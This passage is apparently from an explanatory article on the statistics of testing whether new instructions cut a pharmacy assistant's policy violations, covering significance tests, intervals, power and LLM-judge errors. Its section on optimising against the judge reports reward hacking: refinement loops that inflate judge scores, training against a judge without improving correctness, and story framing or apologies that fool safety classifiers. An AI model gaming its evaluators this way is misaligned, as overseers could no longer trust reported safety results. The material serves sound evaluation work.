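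These guarantees depend on the size of the held-out set, and they don't mean that 40 prompts allow 1,600 failed checks. The noise has to be large enough to hide any one prompt's contribution. With 1,000 prompts, that contribution is 0.1 points, so the noise can be small. With 40 prompts, it is 2.5 points, and noise large enough to hide it could also hide much of the 15-point difference the pharmacy wants to measure. A developer with so few held-out prompts would do better to use them once and write new ones for the next version.

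## Whether chance could explain the reduction

Suppose the pharmacy's developer avoided all of these problems by writing one new set of instructions without looking at the 40 prompts, and by using the same judge and number of attempts in both tests. The number of flags could still have fallen from 10 to 4 by chance. The new instructions might have worked less well on another 40 prompts of the same kind, and the assistant might have answered even the same 40 differently on a second try.

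### A range for each rate and for the change

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. For small tests, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It includes every true rate for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors (the standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation). If a share p of n responses drew flags and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

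[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of 14% to 40% for the 10 flags in the first test and 4% to 23% for the 4 flags in the second. The two ranges overlap, but that doesn't show the rates are the same. The developer needs a range for the change itself.

The simplest method treats the two tests as if they had used different prompts. It works with the logarithm of the risk ratio, because chance errors in a ratio are more symmetrical on that scale. The logarithm of 0.4 is −0.92, and its standard error is:

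√(1/4 − 1/40 + 1/10 − 1/40) = 0.55

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a risk ratio between 0.14 and 1.17, so the true change could be anything from an 86% fall to a 17% rise. A similar calculation for the absolute reduction gives −1 to 31 percentage points, where a negative number means violations rose. Both ranges include no change, so on this analysis chance could explain the whole improvement.

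### The eight prompts that changed

However, the two tests used the same prompts, so the developer can learn more by comparing the results prompt by prompt. The 32 prompts with the same result both times provide no evidence about whether the new instructions helped or hurt. Of the other eight, seven led to a violation only under the old instructions and one only under the new ones.

If the new instructions made no difference to the overall rate, a prompt whose result changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability that at least seven of eight changes would favour the new instructions would then be 9/256, or 3.5%. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits the other way gives 7.0%. This 0.070 is the p-value from the exact version of McNemar's test, meaning the probability of a split at least this uneven under that assumption. By convention,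 researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

A common variant, the mid-p test, counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the pharmacy, it gives a p-value of 0.039, which is significant.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a medical study with the same split. Doctors tested 21 children for overreactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the problem and one lost it. The study had about half as many pairs as the pharmacy's test, but the p-values are again 0.070 and 0.039 because neither significance test uses the pairs that stayed the same.

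Approximate intervals that account for the pairing run from 0.17 to 0.96 for the risk ratio and from 2 to 28 percentage points for the absolute reduction. Both narrowly exclude no change. They are narrower than the unpaired intervals because a prompt that is hard for the old version tends to be hard for the new one too, and comparing the two versions on the same prompts removes that source of variation. To estimate the difference equally precisely with separate sets of prompts, the developer would have needed about 63 prompts in each test.

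| Method | Result | Excludes no change? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, tests treated as separate | 0.14 to 1.17 | No |
| Absolute reduction, tests treated as separate | −1 to 31 points | No |
| McNemar's test, exact | p = 0.070 | No |
| McNemar's test, mid-p | p = 0.039 | Yes |
| Risk ratio, paired | 0.17 to 0.96 | Yes |
| Absolute reduction, paired | 2 to 28 points | Yes |

### Why defensible tests disagree

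The methods in the first two rows are easy to set aside because they ignore the pairing, which wastes information. Choosing between the two versions of McNemar's test is harder, since both use the pairing and the same coin-toss probabilities.

They disagree because eight prompts can split in only a few ways:

| Fixed and broken | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
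| 7 and 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.289 | 0.180 |

No split of the eight prompts gives an exact p-value between 0.008 and 0.070. A developer who uses the exact test with a 5% threshold would therefore reject chance only if all eight had changed in the same direction. Chance alone produces that result 0.8% of the time, so the test is much stricter than the 5% threshold implies.

The mid-p test also rejects chance for a split of 7 to 1, which gives it a false-alarm rate of 7.0% when exactly eight prompts change. That is too high, but the test is stricter at other numbers. With seven changed prompts, for example, it rejects chance only if all seven change in the same direction, and its false-alarm rate is 1.6%. Nobody knows in advance how many prompts will change, so the average false-alarm rate over all possible numbers matters more than the rate at any one number.

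Fagerland and colleagues calculated that average for 9,595 combinations of sample size, event rate and correlation between the pairs. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%, though this isn't mathematically guaranteed. The exact test's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The usual large-sample version of McNemar's test gives the pharmacy a p-value of 0.034. Its false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against ever using the exact test. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI models, also describes the mid-p version as often preferred for small and moderate samples.

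The exact test is more conservative than the mid-p test, so it is more likely to miss real improvements. Suppose the new instructions fix 17.5% of all prompts and break 2.5%, as they did in the pharmacy's test. With 40 prompts, the mid-p test would detect the improvement about 57% of the time and the exact test about 45%.

The mid-p test seems the better choice for a benchmark of this size, but the developer has to choose it before the second test. Running several significance tests and reporting whichever one falls below 0.05 produces a higher false-alarm rate than using any one of them alone. The developer also has to decide beforehand whether to look only for improvement, which would halve the exact p-value to 0.035. Readers should not make much of the difference between 0.039 and 0.070, because both describe the same seven prompts fixed and one broken.

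### Standard error bars on small benchmarks

Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the influential paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that AI developers should treat evaluations as experiments and report how uncertain their scores are. He recommended calculating the standard error with the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped curve. When two systems answer the same questions, he recommended analysing the difference on each question, as the paired interval for the absolute reduction does.

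Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that the theorem is unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They tested this with artificial data, so that they would know the right answers:

1. They drew 100 true success rates at random from the whole range between 0% and 100%.
2. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results with 3 questions, 200 with 10, 200 with 30 and 200 with 100, which made 80,000 sets in all.
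3. They calculated several kinds of interval for each set and counted how often each kind contained the true rate.

A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. With 100 questions, the standard interval did so 92.5% of the time, so it missed about 1.5 times as often as it should have. It did worse with fewer questions. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the data, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval performed well.

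The standard interval contains the true rate 92.5% of the time on average over all possible rates, but much less often when violations are rare. Suppose the true violation rate is 1% and the benchmark has 100 prompts. The test will draw no flags 37% of the time, and the standard interval then shrinks to a single point at 0%, as it did for 0 flags in 40. It therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it about 92% of the time, which is still below 95%. In real results from a 20-question test of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found that some standard intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

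The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian interval. That method starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, and the simulation drew its rates that way, so the interval was bound to have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried cases in which the assumption was wrong, and the Bayesian intervals' coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the standard ones.

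Bowyer and colleagues found the same shortfall in the standard intervals for comparisons between two systems, whether the systems had answered the same questions or different ones. When the questions are different, one non-Bayesian alternative is to combine the two Wilson intervals, which gives an interval of −2 to 31 points for the pharmacy's reduction. When the questions are the same, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that generates 10,000 guesses at the two true rates and the correlation between them, then gives more weight to guesses that fit the results better.

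The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller wrote that the central limit theorem applies to evaluations with a large number of questions, though one of his worked examples has only 164. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the theorem works with thousands of questions, and they also favour paired comparisons. A developer with 40 prompts can follow Miller's advice on test design and replace only his formula for the confidence interval.

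### A Bayesian analysis of the 40 prompts

Unlike a p-value, a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the new instructions helped. The developer starts with a prior, a description of what seemed plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior in which all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely.

If the developer treats the two tests as separate, its updated beliefs about the violation rate are a Beta(11, 31) distribution for the old model and a Beta(5, 37) distribution for the new one. The parameters are the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, each with 1 added for the prior. These distributions give a 95.8% probability that the new rate is lower and a 95% probability that the reduction is between −2 and 31 percentage points.

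The developer can analyze the paired results with a simpler model than the one Bowyer and colleagues recommend. The simpler model treats every split of the prompts among the table's four cells (flagged twice, fixed, broken and never flagged) as equally likely beforehand. It gives a 98.0% probability that the new instructions helped. The reduction has a 95% probability of being between 1 and 27 points, and about a 90% probability of being at least 5 points.

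This model also helps explain why the two versions of McNemar's test disagree. The 2.0% probability that the new instructions did not help is exactly half the mid-p value of 0.039, and this match holds whenever the new instructions fix more prompts than they break. Half the exact p-value is 3.5%, which the developer would get from a prior weighted against the new instructions that adds 1 to the count of broken prompts and nothing to the count of fixed ones.

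The result depends on the prior. A sceptic who believes that most rewritten instructions achieve little might start with a prior equivalent to having already seen six prompts change, three for the better and three for the worse. This lowers the probability that the new instructions helped from 98% to 94%. With 400 prompts and the same proportions, the sceptic's prior would make almost no difference.

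### Related prompts and repeated responses

All of these calculations assume independent prompts, but benchmark authors often write several versions of the same request. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of related prompts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated prompts that would provide as much information. Kaur gives the example of groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of only 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide as much information as about 294 unrelated ones.

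If the pharmacy's 40 prompts were eight questions in five wordings each, and the changes within each group had a correlation of 0.25, the design effect would be 2. The paired interval for the reduction would then widen from 2–28 points to about −4 to 34. Because the wider interval includes zero, the pharmacy could no longer rule out chance.

Miller measured this problem on real evaluations of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Correcting for groups is also harder in small tests. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even Miller's corrected intervals were too narrow when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

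Several responses to the same prompt also form a group. Suppose 20 of the pharmacy's prompts each have a 50% chance of a flag and the other 20 have no chance of one. Two responses to the same prompt then have a correlation of one third. If the developer collected five responses to each of the 40 prompts, the 200 responses would give only as much information as about 86 independent ones. Collecting more responses per prompt could never raise that figure above 120, because the developer would still have only 40 prompts.

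Collecting several responses to each question still helps. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a comparison on 198 questions could reliably detect fell from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested. A prompt that causes a violation in 30% of responses at the normal temperature might never cause one at a temperature of zero, but customers using the normal temperature would still see violations.

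Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports 4 harmful results in 328 prompts, for which Kaur's exact 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. An interval for the share of responses would require the number of harmful responses and the correlation between the five responses to each prompt, neither of which is in the card. Gizmodo reported at the time that Claude 2 had given a harmful response in four of the 328 cases, which most readers would take to mean one response per prompt.

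### How many prompts a comparison needs

A developer can work out before testing whether a benchmark is large enough to detect the improvement it hopes for. The probability of detecting a real change of a given size is called power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Miller's formula for the number of prompts is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ δ²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. V is the variance of the difference on a single prompt, and δ is the smallest change the developer wants to detect. For a fall from 25% to 10% with the pharmacy's pattern of changes, V is about 0.18 and n is 62. If the two tests used separate prompts, each would need 97 prompts.

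*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends a stricter standard of 95% power for studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. To meet that standard, the pharmacy would need about 103 prompts.

Tests must be far larger when violations are rare. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts in each test, even if the developer looks only for improvement. Looking for a change in either direction takes 4,670. Miller's formula gives about 155,000 prompts in each test for detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points from a rate of 1%. Google DeepMind reported a rise of 0.1 percentage points in text violations for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its model card doesn't give the baseline rate.

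These figures assume separate sets of prompts, so a paired test could use fewer. In the best case, where the refinement fixes half of the violations and causes no new ones, a test that looks only for improvement would need about 1,200 prompts to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. That is still 30 times the size of the pharmacy's benchmark.

Kaur also simulated the power of eight public test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate, using separate samples. If the rate started at 1%, none of the eight reached 80%:

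| Test suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The list includes XSTest and SafetyBench only to illustrate benchmark size, because XSTest measures over-refusal and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Four of the eight suites had adequate statistical power when the starting harm rate was 8%.

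Comparing two systems' violation rates is harder than setting an upper limit on one, because both results contain chance errors. AdvBench's 22.6% is therefore compatible with Kaur's finding that 520 clean responses are strong evidence against a 1% violation rate. A developer with 520 prompts may be able to show that violations are now rare, but not that the refinement reduced them.

### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

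When a small test finds a significant reduction, it probably overstates its size. Suppose that, compared with the old instructions, the new ones fix an average of 4 prompts in 40 and break 2, so the flags fall from 10 to 8, a reduction of 5 percentage points.

With 40 prompts, the smallest improvement that can be significant under the mid-p test is five prompts fixed and none broken, a reduction of 12.5 points. Any significant reduction would therefore be at least two and a half times the true one. Significant reductions would occur only about 9% of the time and would average about 16 points, more than three times the true reduction.

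That average is close to the pharmacy's 15 points. A reader would therefore expect about the same result if the instructions were barely better and the developer had published only because the test came out significant, or if the instructions really removed 60% of the violations. The p-value can't distinguish these two cases, so readers need to know whether the developer would have published a disappointing result. This problem is separate from keeping the best of several versions and can arise even if the developer tested only one.

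A larger benchmark reduces the exaggeration because modest improvements can then be significant too. A developer that has already finished a small test can at least report the interval alongside the 60%. The paired interval for the risk ratio includes reductions as small as 4%, and a reader who sees that figure is less likely to take 60% as a firm estimate.

### Testing many policy categories

Developers often divide their policies into categories, such as self-harm, hate speech and medical advice, and compare the results for each. The more categories they test, the more likely one is to seem to change by chance. Suppose a developer tests 20 unrelated categories, the refinement affects none of them, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one significant change is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Half of the false alarms would look like improvements, so the chance of at least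 one false improvement is about 40%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, a p-value would have to be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. This threshold is very hard to meet on small benchmarks. If each category had 40 prompts and 10 of them had flagged responses before the refinement, the p-value from an exact McNemar test could fall below 0.0025 only if the new instructions eliminated all 10 flags and caused no new ones.

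*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections of this kind can hide real risks, and recommends reporting p-values both with and without the correction, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. Its advice concerns tests that look for harm, where missing a real effect is more dangerous than a false positive. The reverse is true when a developer claims an improvement, because customers may rely on a safeguard that does nothing. A developer could reasonably apply the correction only to categories that seem to have improved, and investigate any that seem to have got worse. It could also choose one overall measure before the test and base its main claim on that.

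A category without a significant change may still have become worse. Suppose one category had 4 flags in 40 both before and after, with one prompt fixed and another broken. An approximate 90% interval for the change runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 6 points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test for such cases. The developer decides in advance how large a change would matter, and claims no important change only if the whole 90% interval falls within that limit. If a rise of 2 points would matter to the pharmacy, 40 prompts are too few to rule it out.

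## Whether a flag means a violation

All the intervals so far assume the judge flags responses correctly. More prompts would narrow the intervals, but a judge that flags harmless responses or misses harmful ones will do so on 4,000 prompts as well as on 40. The developer would know the flag rate precisely but still not know the violation rate.

Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of compliant responses that it leaves unflagged. Flags come from violations that the judge catches and from compliant responses that it flags by mistake. If p is the true violation rate:

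flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the pharmacy's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The flagged rates of 25% and 10% then correspond to violation rates of 23.5% and 5.9%, so the true relative reduction is 75%, not 60%. The expected counts show why:

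| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on true violations | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Flags on compliant responses | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Total flags | 10 | 4 |

The refinement removed three quarters of the true violations, but false flags rose slightly because there were more compliant responses to flag by mistake. Even an assistant that never broke the policy would draw about 2 false flags in 40 responses, so the largest reduction the developer could expect to report from a baseline flag rate of 25% is 80%.

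The floor can be much higher. In *PROBE*, the judge flagged 77% of cases and 20% were in violation, so it must have flagged at least 71% of the compliant cases. Removing every violation from that test would lower the flagged rate to 71% at best.

If the judge is equally accurate before and after, its sensitivity cancels out of the relative reduction:

true relative reduction = (flagged rate before − flagged rate after) ÷ (flagged rate before − false-flag rate)

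A judge that misses half of all violations gives the same relative reduction as one that misses none, provided it misses half in both measurements. But the reduction depends heavily on the judge's specificity, which is 1 minus the false-flag rate. The pharmacy's corrected reduction is 65% at a specificity of 0.98, 75% at 0.95 and 100% at 0.90. Below 0.90, the formula gives a negative number of remaining violations.

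### When refinement makes violations harder to detect

The 75% figure assumes that refinement doesn't change the judge's accuracy. If the judge detects fewer of the violations in refined responses, the 4 flags stand for more violations:

| Sensitivity on refined responses | Residual violation rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.9% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 7.7% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 11.1% | 53% |
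| 0.25 | 25.0% | none |

A response loop that replaces flagged responses until one passes lowers the judge's sensitivity on the final responses, even if the judge is unchanged, because the only violations left are ones it missed. Suppose every response has a 23.5% chance of breaking the policy. With the judge's original accuracy, the loop would reduce the true violation rate to 3.1%. But if the same judge then scored the final responses and gave the same verdicts, the reported rate would be zero.

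Rewriting can also change a response's style, which affects safety judges' verdicts. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to retell 100 responses, half of them harmful, as stories. Human labels stayed the same, but the sensitivity of the HarmBench test suite's classifier fell from 0.88 to 0.64, while its specificity rose from 0.78 to 0.86. At those rates, a system with a constant true violation rate of 25% could lower its flagged rate from 38.5% to 26.5%, an apparent reduction of 31%, just by answering in stories. Two of the other three judges also lost sensitivity, but Llama Guard did not. The test had only 50 harmful responses, so the HarmBench classifier's drop in sensitivity amounts to 12 responses.

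An apology can have a similar effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apologetic refusal to the start of responses and left the rest unchanged, so that a harmful answer still followed. They asked 11 judges whether the original or the altered version was safer. The right answer was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology. When the judges compared responses from two different systems, adding apologies to one system's responses raised its win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the judges and lowered it by 8 points with another, Command R. These were comparisons between responses, so they don't measure the sensitivity of yes-or-no flags, and newer judges may be less affected. But a developer whose new instructions ask for a more apologetic tone should check for this effect.

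### Optimising against the judge

Refinement that uses the judge's feedback can also exploit the judge's particular weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of 23 college application essays over five rounds of editing. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above human readers' scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the editing loop. The inflation was weaker with GPT-4, and the gap was no longer statistically significant for GPT-3.5 when author and judge saw different amounts of the editing history.

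Training a model against a judge can greatly reduce flags without reducing errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models against their own verdicts on school mathematics problems, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Flags therefore fell from 28% to 6%, a 79% reduction with no improvement in correctness. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

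Better instructions for the judge may not solve the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that detected, without any hint, that its judge was sensitive to keywords. The paper also reports six rounds of work on a code-quality judge, checked against expert labels for 54 software repositories. Four rounds of rewording the criteria brought no progress, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge had to write its output.

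A judge can miss damage even when its feedback didn't cause it. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a Gemini model transcribe 476 financial tables and revise each one seven times using its own feedback. Accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 12% of the tables got much worse without the judge detecting it. In a smaller control, accuracy fell just as much when the content of the feedback was removed, so the repeated rewriting seems to have caused the decline. On a second collection of documents, average accuracy barely changed.

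None of these loops enforced a safety policy. They make it plausible that sensitivity would fall for the pharmacy, but they don't show whether it would fall to 0.70 or to 0.25. The developer can avoid the most direct form of the problem by scoring the final responses with a judge that wasn't used in the refinement.

### Judges from the same model family

A separate copy of the same model, or a close relative, is a less independent judge than it seems. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed criterion as met in its own output as in the output of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On instruction-following tests, the bias was significant for only two judges. On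 HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. It especially affected criteria that penalise a response for containing something, as most policy rules do.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), also about medical answers, found that hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to favour their own model families, but Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down.

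*CAREBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering risks to children, found no strong tendency for its judges to favour models from their own families. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found none in simulated mental-health counselling, but its two judges often disagreed about what was harmful. For five of the eight models playing the counsellor, the judges agreed on only 46% to 57% of turns, about as often as two coin tosses match.

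A constant preference may barely affect the pharmacy's relative reduction. If the judge is equally lenient towards the assistant's violations before and after, the leniency lowers sensitivity both times and cancels out. The bias matters more if a refiner from the judge's own family rewrites the flagged responses, because the leniency then lowers only the second count. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a conflict of interest when a model scores safety-filtered versions of itself.

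Pombal and colleagues found that using a panel of judges from several model families reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Agreement among the judges also doesn't prove that their verdict is correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks and found that the judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

### How many human labels a correction needs

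The developer has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction with an interval that includes the uncertainty in this estimate as well as in the test. If f is the flagged rate, n the number of test responses, m₁ the number of violations in the calibration set and m₀ the number of compliant responses in it, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

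[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Their interval adds adjustments for small samples. For the pharmacy, it gives these ranges if the calibration set yields a sensitivity of exactly 0.90 and a specificity of exactly 0.95:

| Calibration set | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| None (flagged rates, uncorrected) | 14% to 40% | 4% to 23% |
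| 20 violations and 20 compliant responses | 1% to 43% | 0% to 23% |
| 100 of each | 9% to 42% | 0% to 22% |

Even with 200 human labels, the corrected ranges are wider than the uncorrected ones, because the correction removes bias but adds noise. With only 40, the correction is very uncertain. If the judge passed 19 of 20 compliant responses, the exact 95% interval for its specificity is 75% to 99.9%, so the corrected reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

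The developer's own tests provide few useful labels. At the corrected rates, the 80 responses contain about 12 true violations, only two or three of them from the refined assistant. If there were two and the judge caught both, its sensitivity on refined responses could still be anywhere from 16% to 100%. That range includes 25%, the sensitivity at which the whole improvement disappears. People would have to read about 850 of the refined assistant's responses to find 50 violations.

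Having people judge the responses may be better than correcting the judge's results. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a judge with using them for direct evaluation, assuming that the judge could score unlimited responses. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for calibration to beat direct human evaluation. By their formula, the pharmacy's judge would be worth calibrating at a violation rate of 23.5%, but not at 5.9%.

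### One calibration for both versions

A developer could label fewer responses by measuring the judge's accuracy only on the old assistant's responses and using the result for both versions. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the violation rate differs between the calibration set and the test set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but refining the assistant can change either one.

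*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared calibration can fail badly. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure of judge quality called Youden's J, so it multiplies any mismatch in calibration by 1/J. The multiplier is about 1.2 for the pharmacy's judge, which has a J of 0.85, but would be 10 for a judge with a J of 0.1.

In Fiedler's worst case, the judge Mistral Large scored two models' answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3, which was in fact the more accurate model:

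| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared calibration made the wrong estimate worse, and its interval still excluded zero. Separate calibrations avoided this false confidence, but their interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from human labels for each model and relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. It estimated the direction of the difference correctly but overestimated its size.

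Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference in J between them, with confidence intervals. A small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared calibration will compare the systems correctly. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 3 a statistically significant 8.9 points behind.

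### Expert disagreement and severity

All of these corrections treat human verdicts as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, but policies leave room for real differences of opinion. The pharmacy's experts might disagree about "most adults take one a day", which one might read as a general fact and another as a dose recommendation. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI sometimes disagreed.

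Human readers' errors distort a reduction just as a judge's do. A reader who mislabels 5% of violations and 5% of non-violations would turn true rates of 23.5% and 5.9% into 26% and 10%, and so report a reduction of about 61% instead of 75%. If three readers made such errors independently, their majority verdict would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. A majority vote helps less when the policy itself is ambiguous, because all three may interpret a sentence the same way when three other readers might not. The developer should publish how often the readers disagreed before they discussed the cases, and report the violation count both with and without the disputed responses.

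Counting flags also treats every violation as equally bad. Suppose nine of the pharmacy's ten original violations were mild, recommending the usual amount of a mild skin cream, and one recommended a dangerous dose of a blood thinner. If two mild and two dangerous violations remain, violations have fallen by 60% but dangerous ones have doubled. If one dangerous response is as bad as ten mild ones, total harm has risen from 19 units to 22. The weight of ten is a value judgement, so the developer should publish the count at each level of severity and let readers apply their own weights.

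Using a single cut-off on a severity scale to count violations can hide changes in severity. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated responses from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful. An improvement from 5 to 3 would leave the violation count unchanged, while a smaller improvement from 3 to 2 would lower it by one.

### Reading the 14 flags and the other 66 responses

With 10 flags before refinement and 4 after, people can read every flagged response in an afternoon. They also need to read unflagged ones, since no number of flags can reveal what the judge missed. Suppose they read all 80 responses and find:

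| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses that were violations | 8 of 10 | 2 of 4 |
| Unflagged responses that were violations | 1 of 30 | 2 of 36 |
| Total violations | 9 | 4 |

The true reduction on these prompts is from 9 to 4, or 56%. Someone who read only the 14 flags would have reported a fall from 8 to 2, or 75%. The judge caught 8 of 9 violations before refinement and 2 of 4 after. Chance could easily produce this difference, but it would justify a closer look at the judge.

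Reading all 66 unflagged responses is better than reading a sample, which would save little time and could miss several violations. If the readers checked 12 of the 36 unflagged responses from the second test and found no violations, the other 24 could plausibly contain as many as six. With three readers for each response and two minutes per verdict, the 240 verdicts would take eight hours of reading in total.

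The readers shouldn't know which version wrote a response or whether the judge flagged it. Pan and colleagues' study is a good model because they shuffled the essays from all rounds, gave each essay to three people, and made sure that nobody saw two versions of the same one. To do the same, the pharmacy would need at least six readers, three for each of the two responses to a prompt. It should also mix flagged and unflagged responses, because readers who know that every response was flagged will expect to find violations. Readers may still be able to tell the versions apart if the new instructions produce a recognisable phrase, such as a standard suggestion to ask the pharmacist.

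With a benchmark of 4,000 prompts, reading every response is no longer practical. The developer could instead have people read all the flagged responses and a random sample of 300 unflagged ones from each version. If the sample from the refined assistant contained no violations, the upper 95% confidence limit on the violation rate among its unflagged responses would be 1%. If 10% of its responses were flagged, there could still be about 36 missed violations among the other 3,600.

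## Whether the reduction carries over to deployment

The pharmacy's developer can read all 80 responses to find out how many violations the new instructions removed on these 40 prompts. But customers will ask other questions, in a different mix, so the reduction may not be the same in deployment.

Suppose that 20 of the prompts ask outright for a dose (type A) and the other 20 only mention a medicine in passing (type B). The new instructions cut the flags on type A from 8 to 2 and leave the flags on type B at 2, so the total falls from 10 to 4. Suppose also that 5% of customers' questions are type A and 95% are type B, with the same flagged rates as in the test:

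before: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%

after: 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 10% = 10%

The relative reduction is 13% instead of 60%, although the assistant treats each type of question exactly as it did in the test.

The overall reduction is the average of the reductions for each question type, weighted by the share of flags that each type caused before refinement. Flags fell by 75% on type A and not at all on type B. Type A caused 80% of the flags in the test, so the overall reduction was 80% of 75%, or 60%. Among customers, type A causes only 17% of the flags, so the reduction would be 17% of 75%, or 13%. If customers' type B questions almost never drew a flag, type A would cause nearly all the flags and the reduction would be larger than in the test, approaching 75%.

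A developer who knows the mix of real questions can reweight the test results in this way, but the result becomes very sensitive to individual flags. Here 20 prompts carry 95% of the weight, so one more type B flag after refinement would change the 13% reduction to a 28% increase, and one fewer would change it to a 54% reduction.

### OpenAI's update on sensitive conversations

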